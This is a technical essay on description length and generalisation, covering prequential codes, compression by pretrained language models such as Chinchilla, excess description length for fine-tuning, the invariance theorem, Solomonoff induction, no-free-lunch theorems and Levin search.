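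The training program adds little to the length of the encoded text. If a model with a billion weights is trained on 20 billion tokens with an average loss of 2.9 bits (2 nats) per token, the encoded text takes about 7.2 GB. A program as long as NNCP's would add less than 0.01%, and specifying the number of tokens takes only 35 bits. With 2 billion tokens, the text takes about 0.72 GB and the program adds 0.09%. The loss is higher early in training, so the real messages would be longer and these percentages smaller.

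The program's size matters more when the aim is to describe the trained model rather than the text. The requential code takes about one bit per weight for models trained on 20 tokens per weight. A model with a billion weights therefore takes 125 MB, and a 0.63-MB program adds about 0.5% to that. A model with 10 million weights takes 1.25 MB, and the same program adds about 50%. Bounds on small language models could therefore change noticeably if they included the training code.

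### When the program changes the ranking

Suppose learner A gives a shorter message than learner B. Leaving out their programs reverses the true order if A's program is longer by more than A saves:

K(A) − K(B) > L(B) − L(A)

where L(A) and L(B) are the two codelengths.

This happens in Mahoney's benchmark. A program called pcompress encodes the text in 163.39 MB, and another called bbb needs 164.03 MB. But the decompressor for pcompress takes 1.37 MB and the one for bbb takes 0.01 MB, so bbb has the smaller total and ranks higher. The ranking depends on the size of the dataset, because pcompress saves 0.64 MB per gigabyte of text and would overtake bbb after about 2.1 GB if the saving continued at the same rate.

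Some published comparisons of image networks are equally uncertain. Bornschein and colleagues shortened the MNIST code from 4.1 to 3.0 kbits, which saves about 140 bytes. But their learner needs extra code to adjust the confidence of its predictions and keep track of several positions in the old data, and that code could easily take more than 140 bytes. Switching between models saved Blier and Ollivier only about 50 bits on MNIST, or six bytes, and it is hard to write a program for switching that short. On ImageNet, the new method saved about 2,000 kbits, or 250 kB, which is much more than a few extra lines of code would take.

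The same calculation suggests that large pretrained models have no chance in a contest like the Hutter Prize. *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* considers a model that is a terabyte larger than its rival and saves 0.01 bits per byte of text. The larger model would have to compress about 800 TB of text to make up the difference. The essay concludes that counting the model's size prevents cheating but excludes the models that matter most today. This is correct when the text is a single gigabyte, but it doesn't apply to large networks that the receiver can train while decoding, because their size adds almost nothing to the length of the program.

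### Choosing seeds and settings

Tuning adds few bits if researchers list the candidates in advance, since naming one of N configurations takes log₂ N bits. Blier and Ollivier chose the best of five models on CIFAR-10, including the uniform code, so the choice added 2.3 bits to their message.

Seeds work in the same way, though choosing one can save more bits than it takes to specify. Suppose the codelength varies from seed to seed with a standard deviation of 200 bits. The best of 1,000 seeds would then give a message about 650 bits shorter than average, and specifying that seed would take 10 bits. But most of the improvement may be luck with these particular labels, so a seed chosen this way need not do any better on new ones.

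Researchers usually look at each result before deciding what to try next. Suppose they run t tests, and each shows only whether the latest configuration beat the previous best. There are up to 2^t possible sequences of results, and each could lead to a different final configuration, so specifying the final configuration can take t bits.

With 50,000 test pictures and δ = 0.05, the Occam bound allows the true error to exceed the test error by 1.0 percentage point for the best of 1,000 listed configurations. It allows 8.3 points after 1,000 tests in sequence and 59 points after 50,000.

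This calculation is a worst case, because most of the possible series of results never occur and many of them would lead to similar networks. If the final network has a short description, that description can replace the history of the search.

### Rip van Winkle's Razor

Arora and Zhang take this approach. Their expert is a referee who, like Rip van Winkle, has been asleep since the test set was created and must reproduce a network's result from a written description.

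A referee whose knowledge stops in 2012 would understand the instruction "Train with momentum 0.9", because momentum is an older technique. Batch Normalization came later, so the description has to include its formula, not only its name.

Arora and Zhang turn formulas into diagrams and count the bits needed to describe the diagrams. The diagram for batch normalisation has 12 nodes joined by 12 arrows. At 5 bits per arrow, the connections take 60 bits. The operations and one constant take another 33, for a total of 93. The sequence of layers in ResNet-152 takes only 86 bits because a few types of block repeat many times. For English instructions, they count either 1 bit per character or 10 bits per word from a vocabulary of 875 words. The second rate is based on the simplified English used in aircraft maintenance manuals.

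The description doesn't normally include a seed. The recipe only has to work for most random initial weights, say at least half of them. The description is therefore shorter than K(A) as defined here, and a receiver could not use it to decode a prequential message. Leaving out the seed is reasonable when judging a test score, provided nobody picked the seed for its score.

Their bound on the true error p is the solution of

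p = ê + √(2 ln 2 × p(1 − p) × (k + log₂(C/δ)) / N)

where ê is the test error, k is the length of the description and C is the greatest length allowed, which they set at 5,000 bits. The proof adds up the chances of a misleading score over all descriptions, like that of the Occam bound. The factor p(1 − p) makes it tighter, because the number of errors in a sample varies less when errors are rare. For a description of 426 bits and a test error of 4.49%, this formula gives 7.39%, whereas the simpler Occam bound gives 9.95%.

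| Network | Test error | Shortest count | Bound | Longest count | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 4.49% | 426 bits | 7.39% | 1,032 bits | 9.49% |
| DenseNet-264 | 5.29% | 362 bits | 8.08% | 980 bits | 10.35% |

The shortest counts assume that the referee already knows AlexNet, the 2012 network from which both of these networks inherited parts of their training recipe. Arora and Zhang justify this assumption on the grounds that AlexNet's designers developed it on an earlier ImageNet dataset, from 2010. The bounds are too loose to show that ResNet-152 is the better of the two.

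These counts are far below the 25 kbits of a Keras script because they leave out the large amount that the referee already knows. That also makes them somewhat arbitrary. Arora and Zhang justify the rate of 1 bit per character partly by the performance of a language model from long after 2012, but a referee asleep since 2012 would have had to use older methods. The 2009 Hutter Prize record works out to 1.28 bits per character on a smaller Wikipedia file. At that rate, ResNet-152's description without AlexNet would grow from 729 bits to at most 933, still within the table's range.

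Short descriptions are also easy to get wrong. Arora and Zhang's main text gives the basic number of filters in ResNet-152 as 32, but their appendix gives 64. A referee who followed the main text would build a different network. Correcting the number would add hardly any bits, so the bounds would still hold. However, nobody has tested the descriptions on a referee with the required gap in their knowledge.

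More direct evidence also suggests that reusing test sets has done little harm. Other researchers collected new test pictures for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, following the original methods as closely as they could. Well-known models did worse on the new pictures, with errors up to 10–15% higher. But Arora and Zhang note that models designed before ImageNet existed showed a similar drop, which suggests that it came from a difference between the old and new pictures. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, avoided this problem by studying over a hundred Kaggle contests in which entrants had tested their models repeatedly on one set of data and the organisers had a second set from the same source. They found little sign of substantial overfitting to the first set.

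## Pretrained models as learners

A short program can describe a network that starts from random weights, because a seed and a simple rule generate those weights. Many learners now start from weights produced by earlier training on a large collection of other data. Engineers then either train the network further on the new task, which is called fine-tuning, or leave its weights unchanged and put examples of the task in the prompt. Either way, the pretrained weights are part of the learner, and the receiver can't regenerate them from a seed.

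A network with 70 billion weights of 16 bits each takes up 140 GB. If a sender uses it to compress a 1 GB file and has to send the network too, the message will be at least 140 times as long as the file, however good the predictions are.

### Compression with and without the weights

Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) calculated both totals for the language models of the time, including DeepMind's Chinchilla, in *Language Modeling Is Compression*. They took 1 GB each of Wikipedia text, greyscale image patches and recorded speech, and cut each file into pieces of 2,048 bytes. A model with frozen weights predicted each piece from left to right, and arithmetic coding turned its probabilities into bits. This is a prequential code in which the learner is the pretrained network, and it learns from the new data only through the prompt.

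The raw rate in the table is the size of the encoded data as a percentage of the original. The adjusted rate also counts 2 bytes for every weight.

| Compressor | Wikipedia, raw | Wikipedia, adjusted | Images, raw | Speech, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3% | 32.3% | 70.7% | 36.4% |
| LZMA2 | 23.0% | 23.0% | 57.9% | 29.9% |
| Small transformer (3.2 million weights) | 17.0% | 17.7% | 215.8% | 228.2% |
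| Chinchilla, 1 billion weights | 11.3% | 211.3% | 62.2% | 24.9% |
| Chinchilla, 7 billion weights | 10.2% | 1,410.2% | 54.7% | 23.6% |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion weights | 8.3% | 14,008.3% | 48.0% | 21.0% |

Chinchilla had trained mainly on text, yet its largest version compressed pictures and speech better than the purpose-built formats PNG (58.5%) and FLAC (30.3%). In their abstract, Delétang and colleagues report Chinchilla's rates as 43.4% for images and 16.4% for speech, which are lower than those in their table. The Wikipedia result of 8.3% is harder to interpret because Chinchilla's training data included Wikipedia, and memorised articles may have lowered the rate. The adjusted rate avoids this problem because it counts the weights, which contain anything the network memorised.

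When the compressed size includes the weights, the small transformer is the only network in the table that compresses better than LZMA2, and only on the Wikipedia file. Delétang and colleagues had trained it on the first tenth of that file. It more than doubled the size of the image and speech data.

They also trained transformers of many sizes and tested them on 10 MB, 100 MB and 1 GB of Wikipedia. Each amount of text had a best model size, beyond which the extra weights took more bits to describe than they saved. The best size increased with the amount of text. The larger Chinchilla models still predicted better, as their raw rates show, so the finding is about the combined length of the weights and the compressed text.

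The table gives a rough idea of how much text a large model must compress to make up for its own size. The 70-billion-weight Chinchilla saves 14.7 percentage points more than LZMA2, so at that rate it would offset its 140 GB of weights after about 950 GB of text. It would overtake the 7-billion-weight version only after about 6.6 TB.

Later claims of record compression need the same check. *Meet LLMc* (2025), from the University of Washington research group SyFI, reports that a language model's compression ratio "beats anything out there" in initial tests. The method encodes each token by its rank in the model's list of predictions, so likely tokens take few bits. For files of ordinary size, the claim can hold only if the compressed size excludes the weights, since even a billion weights at 16 bits each take 2 GB. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* makes the same criticism of two earlier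 papers that reported beating standard compressors.

### Ways of counting pretraining

Counting 16 bits per weight probably exaggerates how much information a network contains. Ordinary file compressors hardly shrink the weights, as LZMA2 reduced those of one transformer only to 89.1% of their original size. But Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, estimate that language models can store only 2 bits of factual knowledge per weight. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) cites a figure of about 3.6 bits per weight for models trained on random tokens. Such tokens have no pattern, so a model can only predict them by storing them.

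At 3.6 bits per weight, a 70-billion-weight network could hold about 32 GB. This is a storage limit rather than a code that a receiver could decode. Qiu and colleagues' requential code is decodable in principle, and at its rate of roughly one bit per weight, the same network would take about 9 GB. Both figures are much larger than a 1 GB file.

Another option is to count the pretraining program and its training text, because the receiver could use them to rebuild the weights. Jack Rae, then a team lead at OpenAI, argued in a 2023 talk, "Compression for AGI", that the largest language models are state-of-the-art lossless compressors (abstract in Fu, 2023, *MLSys Seminar Episodes 76 + 77*). A network with hundreds of billions of weights can be a good compressor because a sender who uses a prequential code never transmits the weights. Delétang and colleagues describe the length of this code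 as the summed log loss plus the size of the training script. Bellard's *Lossless Data Compression with Neural Networks* (2019) applies this approach in working compressors.

A rough calculation supports Rae when the data are the training text itself. At 20 tokens per weight, a 70-billion-weight model trains on 1.4 trillion tokens, or about 5.6 TB of text at four characters per token. With an average loss of 2.9 bits per token, the encoded text takes about 510 GB, and the training script adds almost nothing. Sending the weights as well would bring the total to 650 GB, compared with about 1,300 GB for the text at LZMA2's rate. The loss must be measured on the first pass through the text, because on later passes the model has already trained on each token.

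This accounting helps less with a new 1 GB file. A receiver without the training text would need 510 GB of data to rebuild the weights, but sending them directly would take only 140 GB. A receiver who already had the text would need only the script to rebuild them.

Rae's abstract also endorses an old hypothesis that the better a model compresses its source data, the more general the abilities it learns from it. Establishing this requires testing the abilities separately, because the codelength only measures how well the model predicted the next piece of its training text.

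The sender can also spread the description length of the weights over many tasks, but if the tasks are small, this takes a very large number of them. The CIFAR-10 labels take 166 kbits, or 21 kB, under the uniform code. Even if a 140 GB network reduced such labels to nothing, the sender would need nearly 7 million datasets of that size to save as many bits as the weights take.

Finally, one can assume that both parties already have the pretrained model and count only what is new. The weights then don't count against success on the new data, just as initial weights set by tossing coins don't, provided pretraining finished before anyone collected those data. But if test questions or their answers had leaked into the pretraining text, the network could resemble the learner that contains a list of the labels.

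If the pretrained weights are shared, the part left to describe can be very small. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights can close up to half the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fine-tuned one. If a shared seed picks the weights, 100 new values at 16 bits each take 1,600 bits. With 60,000 independent examples and δ = 0.05, the Occam bound would limit the gap between training and true error rates to 9.6 percentage points, or 3.1 points for 10 weights. The billions of other weights don't loosen the bound, provided they were fixed without using these examples. The bound doesn't explain how pretraining produced weights that need so little adjustment.

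### Learning from examples in the prompt

*In-context learning and Occam's razor* develops the idea of spreading a learner over many tasks. In in-context learning, a network reads labelled examples in its prompt and predicts the next label without changing its weights. The weights act as the learning algorithm, and the internal signals that the prompt produces act as the trained model. During training, the network's loss on a dataset D is

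L(D; A) = Σ −log₂ p(next label | earlier examples)

which is the prequential codelength of D with the network as learner A. Next-token training therefore minimises a prequential codelength directly, whereas gradient descent on a single task only minimises the training loss.

To keep the network from storing the labels of one dataset, the paper trains it on many datasets from different tasks and minimises the sum of L(D; A) over all of them. The same weights are used for every task, so labels stored from one dataset don't help with the others.

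One of its tasks is based on the game Mastermind. Each dataset has a secret code of eight digits, each with six possible values. The inputs are random guesses, and the labels give the number of digits in the right position and the number that are correct in any position. The network has to predict the labels of new guesses. There were 10,000 training tasks with 1,000 guesses each.

Training on 10,000 tasks doesn't by itself rule out memorisation, because the transformer could store every secret code. Each code takes about 20.7 bits, so all 10,000 take about 207,000 bits. Going by its published dimensions, the transformer has at least two million weights, which could store over 7 million bits at 3.6 bits each. The evaluation on 100 new tasks is better evidence against memorisation, because there are about 1.7 million possible codes and a new one would rarely have appeared in training.

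The learner's description is still long when it is divided among many tasks. Two million weights at 16 bits each, spread over 10,000 tasks, come to 3,200 bits per task, whereas writing down the secret code takes 21 bits. Each task's share shrinks only if people use the network for more tasks.

The paper's most informative experiment compares two in-context learners with the same architecture. One was trained to predict labels for new inputs, the other for inputs already in the prompt. To prevent the second from looking up the answer, both had to compress the prompt into a short list of numbers before predicting. With long prompts, the two did equally well on new examples. With short prompts, the learner trained on new inputs did better, especially on harder tasks. When both were given 15 noisy points to fit, the learner trained on inputs already in the prompt produced needlessly complicated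 polynomials. Since the two differed only in which label they had to predict, this is good evidence that training on unseen labels leads to simpler fits.

The comparison with gradient descent is less even. The researchers trained an ordinary network from random weights on each dataset, stopping when validation loss stopped improving, whereas the in-context learners had already trained on 10,000 tasks of the same kind. In linear regression, for example, an in-context learner could start out expecting a straight-line relation, while the ordinary network had to discover one. In-context learners predicted better when examples were scarce, even when the ordinary network had extra regularisation. With more data the ordinary network caught up, and on Mastermind it overtook them. The paper attributes the early advantage to a preference for simple models, but knowledge from the earlier training may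 also have contributed. That knowledge is part of K(A), and the plotted codelengths exclude it.

The late disadvantage may come from limited computation. An in-context learner processes its examples in one pass through a fixed number of layers, while gradient descent can continue as long as it helps. The architecture mattered too. Only a transformer without the narrow summary of the prompt did well on Mastermind, but other designs were better at predicting sequences from hidden Markov models, a simplified imitation of language.

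The researchers also tested GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, on Mastermind. Its codelength was longer than those of the small specialised networks, and even longer than that of a baseline that ignored the guess and predicted each label at its frequency so far. The prompt explained the rules but required an immediate two-digit answer, so the model could not work through the possibilities in writing. Log loss also penalises confident mistakes heavily, so overconfidence may account for part of the result. Still, the result shows that low loss over a huge range of training text does not guarantee a short code on an unfamiliar task. It is weak evidence about newer models that can reason at length before answering.

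The paper suggests adding another level of training that would also minimise K(A), the complexity of the learner. This would address the missing term directly, since next-token training alone does not penalise K(A).

### Excess description length

For a pretrained model that both parties share, *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* proposes a measure of what fine-tuning adds. Let θ₀ be the shared starting weights, θᵢ the weights after training on i examples, and θ\* the final weights, possibly after further passes through the data. For n examples, the excess description length is

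EDL = Σᵢ −log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θᵢ₋₁) − n × (test loss of θ\*)

The sum is the prequential codelength of the labels. Suppose the labels of 1,000 yes-or-no questions take 400 bits to encode during the first pass, and the final model's average loss on new questions is 0.25 bits. The excess is 400 − (1,000 × 0.25) = 150 bits. If the final model has memorised its training labels, its regret is close to 400 bits, but the excess is still 150 bits.

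For independent examples, the expected excess is n times the difference between the average loss on new cases during the first pass and the final loss on new cases. The excess therefore measures how much generalisation improves but doesn't explain why. A learner that improves quickly can have a smaller excess than one that reaches the same final loss slowly.

The expected excess can't be negative if no training step is expected to raise the loss on new cases, because each term in the sum then compares an earlier model with a final one that is at least as good on average. Very large steps, or training long after the model has begun to overfit, can break this condition. The paper's claim that random labels give an excess near zero regardless of training effort fails for a network that memorises them and becomes confidently wrong about new cases. With ten classes and 1,000 random labels, a codelength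 of 3,322 bits and a final test loss of 5 bits per label would give an excess of −1,678 bits.

The paper uses several other toy models to show what can affect the measure.

- A rule that applies only to rare inputs contributes little. If it saves 1 bit on 2% of cases, it improves the average test loss by 0.02 bits.
- A skill may have many parts that the learner must see separately. With 100 equally common parts, it takes about 519 random examples on average to see them all. The excess per example can rise as the learner approaches full coverage and fall afterwards.
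- A model may first learn the format of the answers and only later how to get them right. The early gain can obscure the later one, so the paper recommends scoring only the answer itself.

In another toy model, a single label settles which of m equally likely rules applies, and so removes log₂ m bits of uncertainty. A yes-or-no label can remove more than one bit in a lucky case, but not on average. Suppose one rule has probability 1/2 and 1,024 others share the rest equally, so the uncertainty is 6 bits. A label that confirms the first rule reduces the uncertainty to zero. The opposite label rules out the first rule and leaves the other 1,024 equally likely, which raises the uncertainty to 10 bits. The two labels are equally likely, so the average reduction is one bit.

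The mutual information between a label and the rule never exceeds the label's entropy. The paper's statement that it can be as large as log₂ m, even when the label has little entropy, is therefore wrong. If one bit is enough to select the right rule, the starting model must already have given that rule a probability of about one half.

### Eliciting a skill or teaching it

The measure could therefore help to distinguish fine-tuning that elicits a skill from fine-tuning that teaches one. Fine-tuning elicits a skill if the pretrained model already had it but didn't show it, and teaches a skill if the model lacked it. Before fine-tuning, a model that has the skill can get the same poor score as one that lacks it. The difference matters for safety, since someone with little data could bring out a dangerous skill that is already present.

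According to the excess description length paper, an elicited skill needs few bits in total, and the excess per example falls steadily as the dataset grows. A skill taught by fine-tuning needs more bits in total, and the excess per example may rise at first. *Bits That Count* (2026) reports experiments with several model families on tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions. In many cases, a few bits in a single example were enough to elicit much of a model's maximum performance. Teaching a model to a comparable level took orders of magnitude more information.

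A falling excess per example doesn't prove that a skill was already present. Laplace's rule, for example, starts with no information about a coin's bias. For a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, the rule's expected excess is 0.24 bits per toss after one toss, 0.22 after two and 0.20 after three. The learner is acquiring something new, but the curve looks like elicitation because there is only one simple thing to learn.

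The measure also has a practical use with adapters, small sets of extra weights that engineers train while leaving the main network unchanged. The excess description length paper reports that adapters start to do worse than full fine-tuning above roughly 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trainable weight for elicited skills, and above about 1 bit for taught ones. The threshold for taught skills could plausibly be a storage limit, since networks can store a few bits per weight. The threshold for elicited skills is so low that adapters probably fall behind for some other reason. The paper leaves the cause of both thresholds open.

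How much an adapter stores also depends on the training method. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, adapters trained on two-digit secrets stored 92% of the bits under supervised fine-tuning and none under a form of reinforcement learning.

All these quantities are relative to the shared starting weights, θ₀. In one experiment summarised in the excess description length paper, researchers taught models multiplication before fine-tuning them on a task that required it. The task then looked like elicitation, and the information thresholds fell by a factor of 10 to 100. The earlier training had put information about multiplication into θ₀, which the measure doesn't count. θ₀ is the right baseline for someone who already has the weights and wants to know how little data would bring out a skill. A receiver without the weights would also need them, or the data and program that produced them.

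## The choice of language and the cost of computation

The length of a learner's program depends on the language it is written in, but not on how long it takes to run. Both facts limit what K(A) can explain.

### The invariance theorem

A programming language is universal if one can express any computation in it. For any two universal languages U and V, there is a number c such that every string x satisfies

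K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c

The proof uses a translator written in U, which is a program that reads any V program and runs it. Putting the translator in front of the shortest V program for x gives a U program that prints x and is longer than the V program by c, the length of the translator. The translator doesn't depend on x, so neither does c. Swapping the languages gives the reverse inequality, with a translator written in V. This result is called the invariance theorem, and it holds for learners as well as strings.

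The effect of the constant c vanishes as the number of examples grows. If c is 10,000 bits, changing the language can raise the Occam bound on a rule's error by 11.6 percentage points with 60,000 examples, but by only about 0.01 points with 60 million.

On a small dataset, the same constant can be larger than any difference that matters. Blier and Ollivier's message for the MNIST labels is 4,100 bits long, and Bornschein and colleagues later shortened it by 1,100 bits. Changing the language can shift the difference between two learners by up to the sum of both translators' lengths, because it may lengthen one program and shorten the other. On the Wikipedia benchmark, by contrast, the two best programs in the earlier table are about 8 million bits apart, so a constant of 10,000 bits would not change their order.

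Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff induction* that if we fix two languages and then let the data grow, the data's complexities per symbol in the two languages converge. But if the data are fixed first, someone can choose two languages in which the complexities of those data differ by any amount.

### A learner one bit long

For any learner A, we can build a language in which A is one bit long. We start with any universal language and define a new one in which the program "0" runs A, and a program that starts with "1" runs whatever follows it as a program in the old language. The new language is still universal, and every old program becomes only one bit longer.

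Let A be a learner that contains a list of the CIFAR-10 training labels. If the labels are irregular, describing A in an ordinary language takes at least about 166,000 bits, so adding K(A), the length of A's shortest description, to the message length counts the labels stored in the learner. In the new language, which has A built in, the learner and message together take one bit. The invariance theorem still holds, because a translator from the new language to the ordinary one must contain A, including the labels.

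The bounds on luck also still hold, because they require someone to fix the language before seeing the labels. Someone who built this language beforehand would have had to guess all 50,000 labels, while someone who built it afterwards has to count the bits needed to describe it. This requirement rules out only languages tailored to the data, so it gives no reason to prefer one language fixed in advance over another.

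The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised a similar problem in the 1950s with the invented word "grue". An object is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. But if all emeralds are grue, any emerald first examined after that date will be blue.

How complicated a colour is to define depends on which words the language treats as basic. "Grue" seems contrived in English because its definition mentions a date. But in a language where the basic words are "grue" and "bleen", which is "grue" with green and blue swapped, "green" has to be defined as "grue if examined before the date, and bleen otherwise".

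Suppose it takes 40 bits to define grue in terms of green and blue, and 40 bits to define green in terms of grue and bleen. A universal mixture based on ordinary colour words then gives the green rule 2^40 times the weight of the grue rule, and a mixture based on grue and bleen reverses that ratio. As with the rival programs for indoor and outdoor pictures, the early cases fit both rules and leave the ratio unchanged. The second mixture can therefore lose about 40 bits on the first green emerald after the date in grue's definition.

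### Does Solomonoff's predictor justify Occam's razor?

The universal mixture gives short programs more weight, and it provably learns to predict any computable source. Sterkenburg argues that these facts don't show that it predicts well because it favours simplicity. A mixture's extra loss compared with any predictor in it is at most the negative logarithm of that predictor's starting weight. This bound holds for any positive weights that sum to at most one, whether or not they favour short programs. The mixture eventually does well because it gives every computable source some weight. Sterkenburg also cites a theorem that choosing a universal machine amounts to choosing the weights, so the same mixtures can be described without mentioning program length.

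This argument is hard to answer if the data are endless. But a preference for short programs can still matter a great deal with finite data, because the weights determine whether the extra loss is 40 bits or 166,000. The theorem applies equally to all positive weights, so the reason for preferring short programs must come from the kind of data one expects.

A practical learner also cannot have the mixture's guarantee, by an argument that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor of yes-or-no outcomes, we can construct a computable sequence by calculating the predictor's probabilities at each step and choosing an outcome to which it gave at most one half. The predictor loses at least one bit per outcome forever on this sequence, although another short program may predict it perfectly. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) adds that different computable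 approximations to the mixture do not always converge with one another.

Sterkenburg also shows that "approximates Solomonoff's predictor" is a very weak description, because any computable learner counts as an approximation under some choice of universal machine and time limit. This affects how to read the finding by Mingard and colleagues that random networks favour functions whose outputs compress well with a Lempel–Ziv method. Sterkenburg considers the finding interesting and possibly significant, but sees little use in treating that method as a stand-in for a universal measure of simplicity. It is more useful to ask which kinds of data suit this preference.

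### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems seem to rule out any general reason to prefer one learner over another. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates them with the example of predicting whether a bowl of oatmeal will be tasty on each of three days. There are 8 possible histories and 128 methods of predicting each day from the days before. Every method is right every day in one history, wrong once in three histories, wrong twice in another three, and wrong every day in the last. If all histories are equally likely, every method is wrong half the time on average.

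Under that assumption, the outcomes are effectively coin tosses. Sterkenburg and Grünwald write that it can be seen as an explicit assumption that learning is impossible. They accept the weaker conclusion that no method which takes only data as input can succeed everywhere. Many standard methods, however, also take a model as input, meaning a set of candidate rules that the user supplies. If the set is suitable, the theory can guarantee that the method does nearly as well as the best rule in it. There is therefore a reason to minimise training error rather than maximise it, even though no theorem determines which rules the user should include.

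*Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) also concludes that simplicity has no absolute justification but can have one relative to a model. In MDL, the user supplies the language, and the Occam bound helps only if some rule is short in that language and fits the data.

In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue that the labels in real data can usually be compressed. They derive a no-free-lunch theorem from the fact that random labels do not compress. They then use trained networks to compress the labels of image collections and of most of the data tables they tried, by far more than chance would allow. For the images, they also report how many bits the architecture and the decompressor take.

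In another experiment, they applied convolutional networks to tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, turning each column into one pixel of a picture. These networks are designed for pictures in which neighbouring pixels are related, but here neighbouring pixels had no meaningful relation. The networks still generalised well, and bounds based on their compressed size accounted for most of their accuracy.

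This is good evidence against treating all labellings as equally likely, but weaker evidence that real data are simple regardless of the language used to describe them. People collected those tables because they expected the columns to help predict the label, so the tables are not a fair sample of everything one could try to predict. Goldblum and colleagues also found that GPT-3 gives higher probability to simpler number sequences, but they measured simplicity by the length of a formula made from addition, multiplication and integer division, which are operations that people already find useful.

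### What a programming language already knows

Goldblum and colleagues mention an image classifier, close to the best of its time, that takes 280 characters in PyTorch, a neural network library. At 8 bits per character, that is 2,240 bits. As with the Keras scripts, this count excludes the library, whose developers chose its routines partly because of their work on earlier problems.

General-purpose languages contain less specific knowledge, but probably still some. Built-in decimal arithmetic makes it easy to describe quantities that vary smoothly. Loops make it easy to apply one operation in many places, which suits pictures where a frog may appear on the left or the right. The same learner would take longer to describe in a language without these features.

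Changing the language leaves the compressed data the same and changes only the program's length, by at most the length of the translator. On the Wikipedia benchmark, the total for Bellard's neural network is about 90 MB smaller than for xz, an ordinary file compressor, so even a translator of several megabytes would leave most of that advantage. For MNIST the whole saving is about 24 kB, and a translator for Python and its numerical routines could easily be larger than that.

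A small number of bits can still have a large effect, as the 40 bits in the emerald example do. Convolution takes few bits to specify in PyTorch, yet it can greatly reduce the number of training pictures a network needs. So the language's contribution can be important even if the limit on it is low.

Moving to a barer language doesn't fully solve the problem, because people choose that language too, and judging how bare it is requires yet another language. Musat calls this dependence on the choice of language the main limitation of Solomonoff's theory. He points to a proposal by Ebtekar and colleagues (2026) to favour programs that are short given all existing information. Arora and Zhang's expert referee does much the same with the knowledge available in 2012. Existing knowledge is a sensible baseline for measuring what a new dataset adds, but using it assumes that this knowledge suits new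 problems.

### Short programs that take too long

Gradient descent and exhaustive search are both short programs. An exhaustive learner could list all possible rules in order of length, run each with a time limit, and return the first that fits the labels. If some rule of 1,000 bits fits 60,000 examples within the time limit, this learner finds a rule no longer than that, and the Occam bound limits its error to about 1.2%. The search program might be shorter than a program for training a network, and its guarantee is better than any for gradient descent.

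There can be about 2^1,000 rules to try. A computer that had tested 10^18 rules per second since the Big Bang would have tested only about 2^118. Gradient descent is valuable because it finds a usable network with a feasible amount of computation, but K(A) does not measure computation.

Leonid Levin proposed a measure that includes it. In bits, Levin (2026), in *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories*, a paper that first appeared in 1984, defines the complexity of x as the smallest value of

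Kt(x) = L(p) + log₂ t(p)

over all programs p that print x, where L(p) is the program's length and t(p) its running time. Doubling the running time therefore counts the same as adding one bit to the program.

The measure comes with a search method, now called Levin search or universal search, that applies to any problem whose solutions are easy to check. *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* describes a version that works in rounds.

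1. Start with a budget of T = 1 step.
2. Run each program p for at most 2^(−L(p)) × T steps, including the time to check its answer.
3. If no answer passes the check, double T and start again.

By the Kraft inequality, the shares 2^(−L(p)) add up to at most one, so a round takes at most T steps. A program of L bits that solves the problem in t steps gets enough time once T reaches 2^L × t. Since T doubles each round, the search succeeds before T exceeds twice that amount, and all the rounds together take less than

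4 × 2^L × t

steps. (This leaves out the overhead of switching between programs.) Apart from the factor of 4, the search time is 2 to the power of L + log₂ t, the quantity that Levin's measure minimises.

Levin search is the fastest possible method up to a constant factor, because 2^L does not grow with the size of the problem. But the factor is enormous for programs of ordinary length, and *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* says that this limits the method's use. Blier and Ollivier's compressed script, for example, has roughly 25,000 bits. Even if a program has only 20 bits and solves a problem in one second, the factor alone makes the search take 12 days. For a 50-bit program with the same running time, the search takes about 36 million years.

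Levin's measure adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program, so a long computation adds little when the program is known. A training run of 10^18 steps adds only about 60 bits to the description of the final weights. Exhaustive search for a 1,000-bit rule takes about 2^1000 steps, which adds about 1,000 bits, so describing the rule through the search is no shorter than writing it out.

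### Changing machines under a time limit

A limit on running time also changes the effect of switching languages. In Bushnaq's mixture of programs with limited time and memory, suppose a program μ\* takes t steps on machine U. A second machine V can simulate U, but this takes on the order of t log t steps and a constant factor more memory. If V's limits allow this, the earlier bound on the mixture's total loss still holds on V, with only the length of the translator added.

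For a program of 10^12 steps, log₂ t is about 40, so the second machine needs roughly 40 times as long, multiplied by a constant. If its time limit is too short, μ\* may drop out of the mixture, and the bound then no longer applies. A change of language can therefore remove a useful rule when time is limited, whereas with unlimited time it can only add bits.

Bushnaq expects the translator to be short for the machines people usually consider. He does not claim to know why so many real problems have predictors that run in a practical amount of time. The mixture remains far too slow to run, because the time limit applies to each program separately and the number of programs doubles with every extra bit of length.

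### Structure that a limited observer can use

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* builds the time limit into a two-part code. Let X be a random dataset, and consider all programs P that can both generate datasets and calculate their probabilities within T steps. Among these, let P\* be the one that minimises

|P| + expected value of −log₂ P(X)

where |P| is the program's length. The length of P\* is the epiplexity of X, and the second term is its time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity is meant to measure the structure that an observer with limited computing time can extract, while the entropy measures what still looks random to that observer.

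For fair coin tosses, the best program is a few lines long and each toss takes one bit to encode, so epiplexity is low and entropy is high. Both are low for a string of alternating zeros and ones. The output of a secure pseudorandom generator with a random seed looks like coin tosses to any program that runs in a reasonable time. The paper proves that this output has epiplexity close to a small constant and entropy close to the maximum. Its Kolmogorov complexity and Levin's measure are both low, because a short, fast program can print it from the seed.

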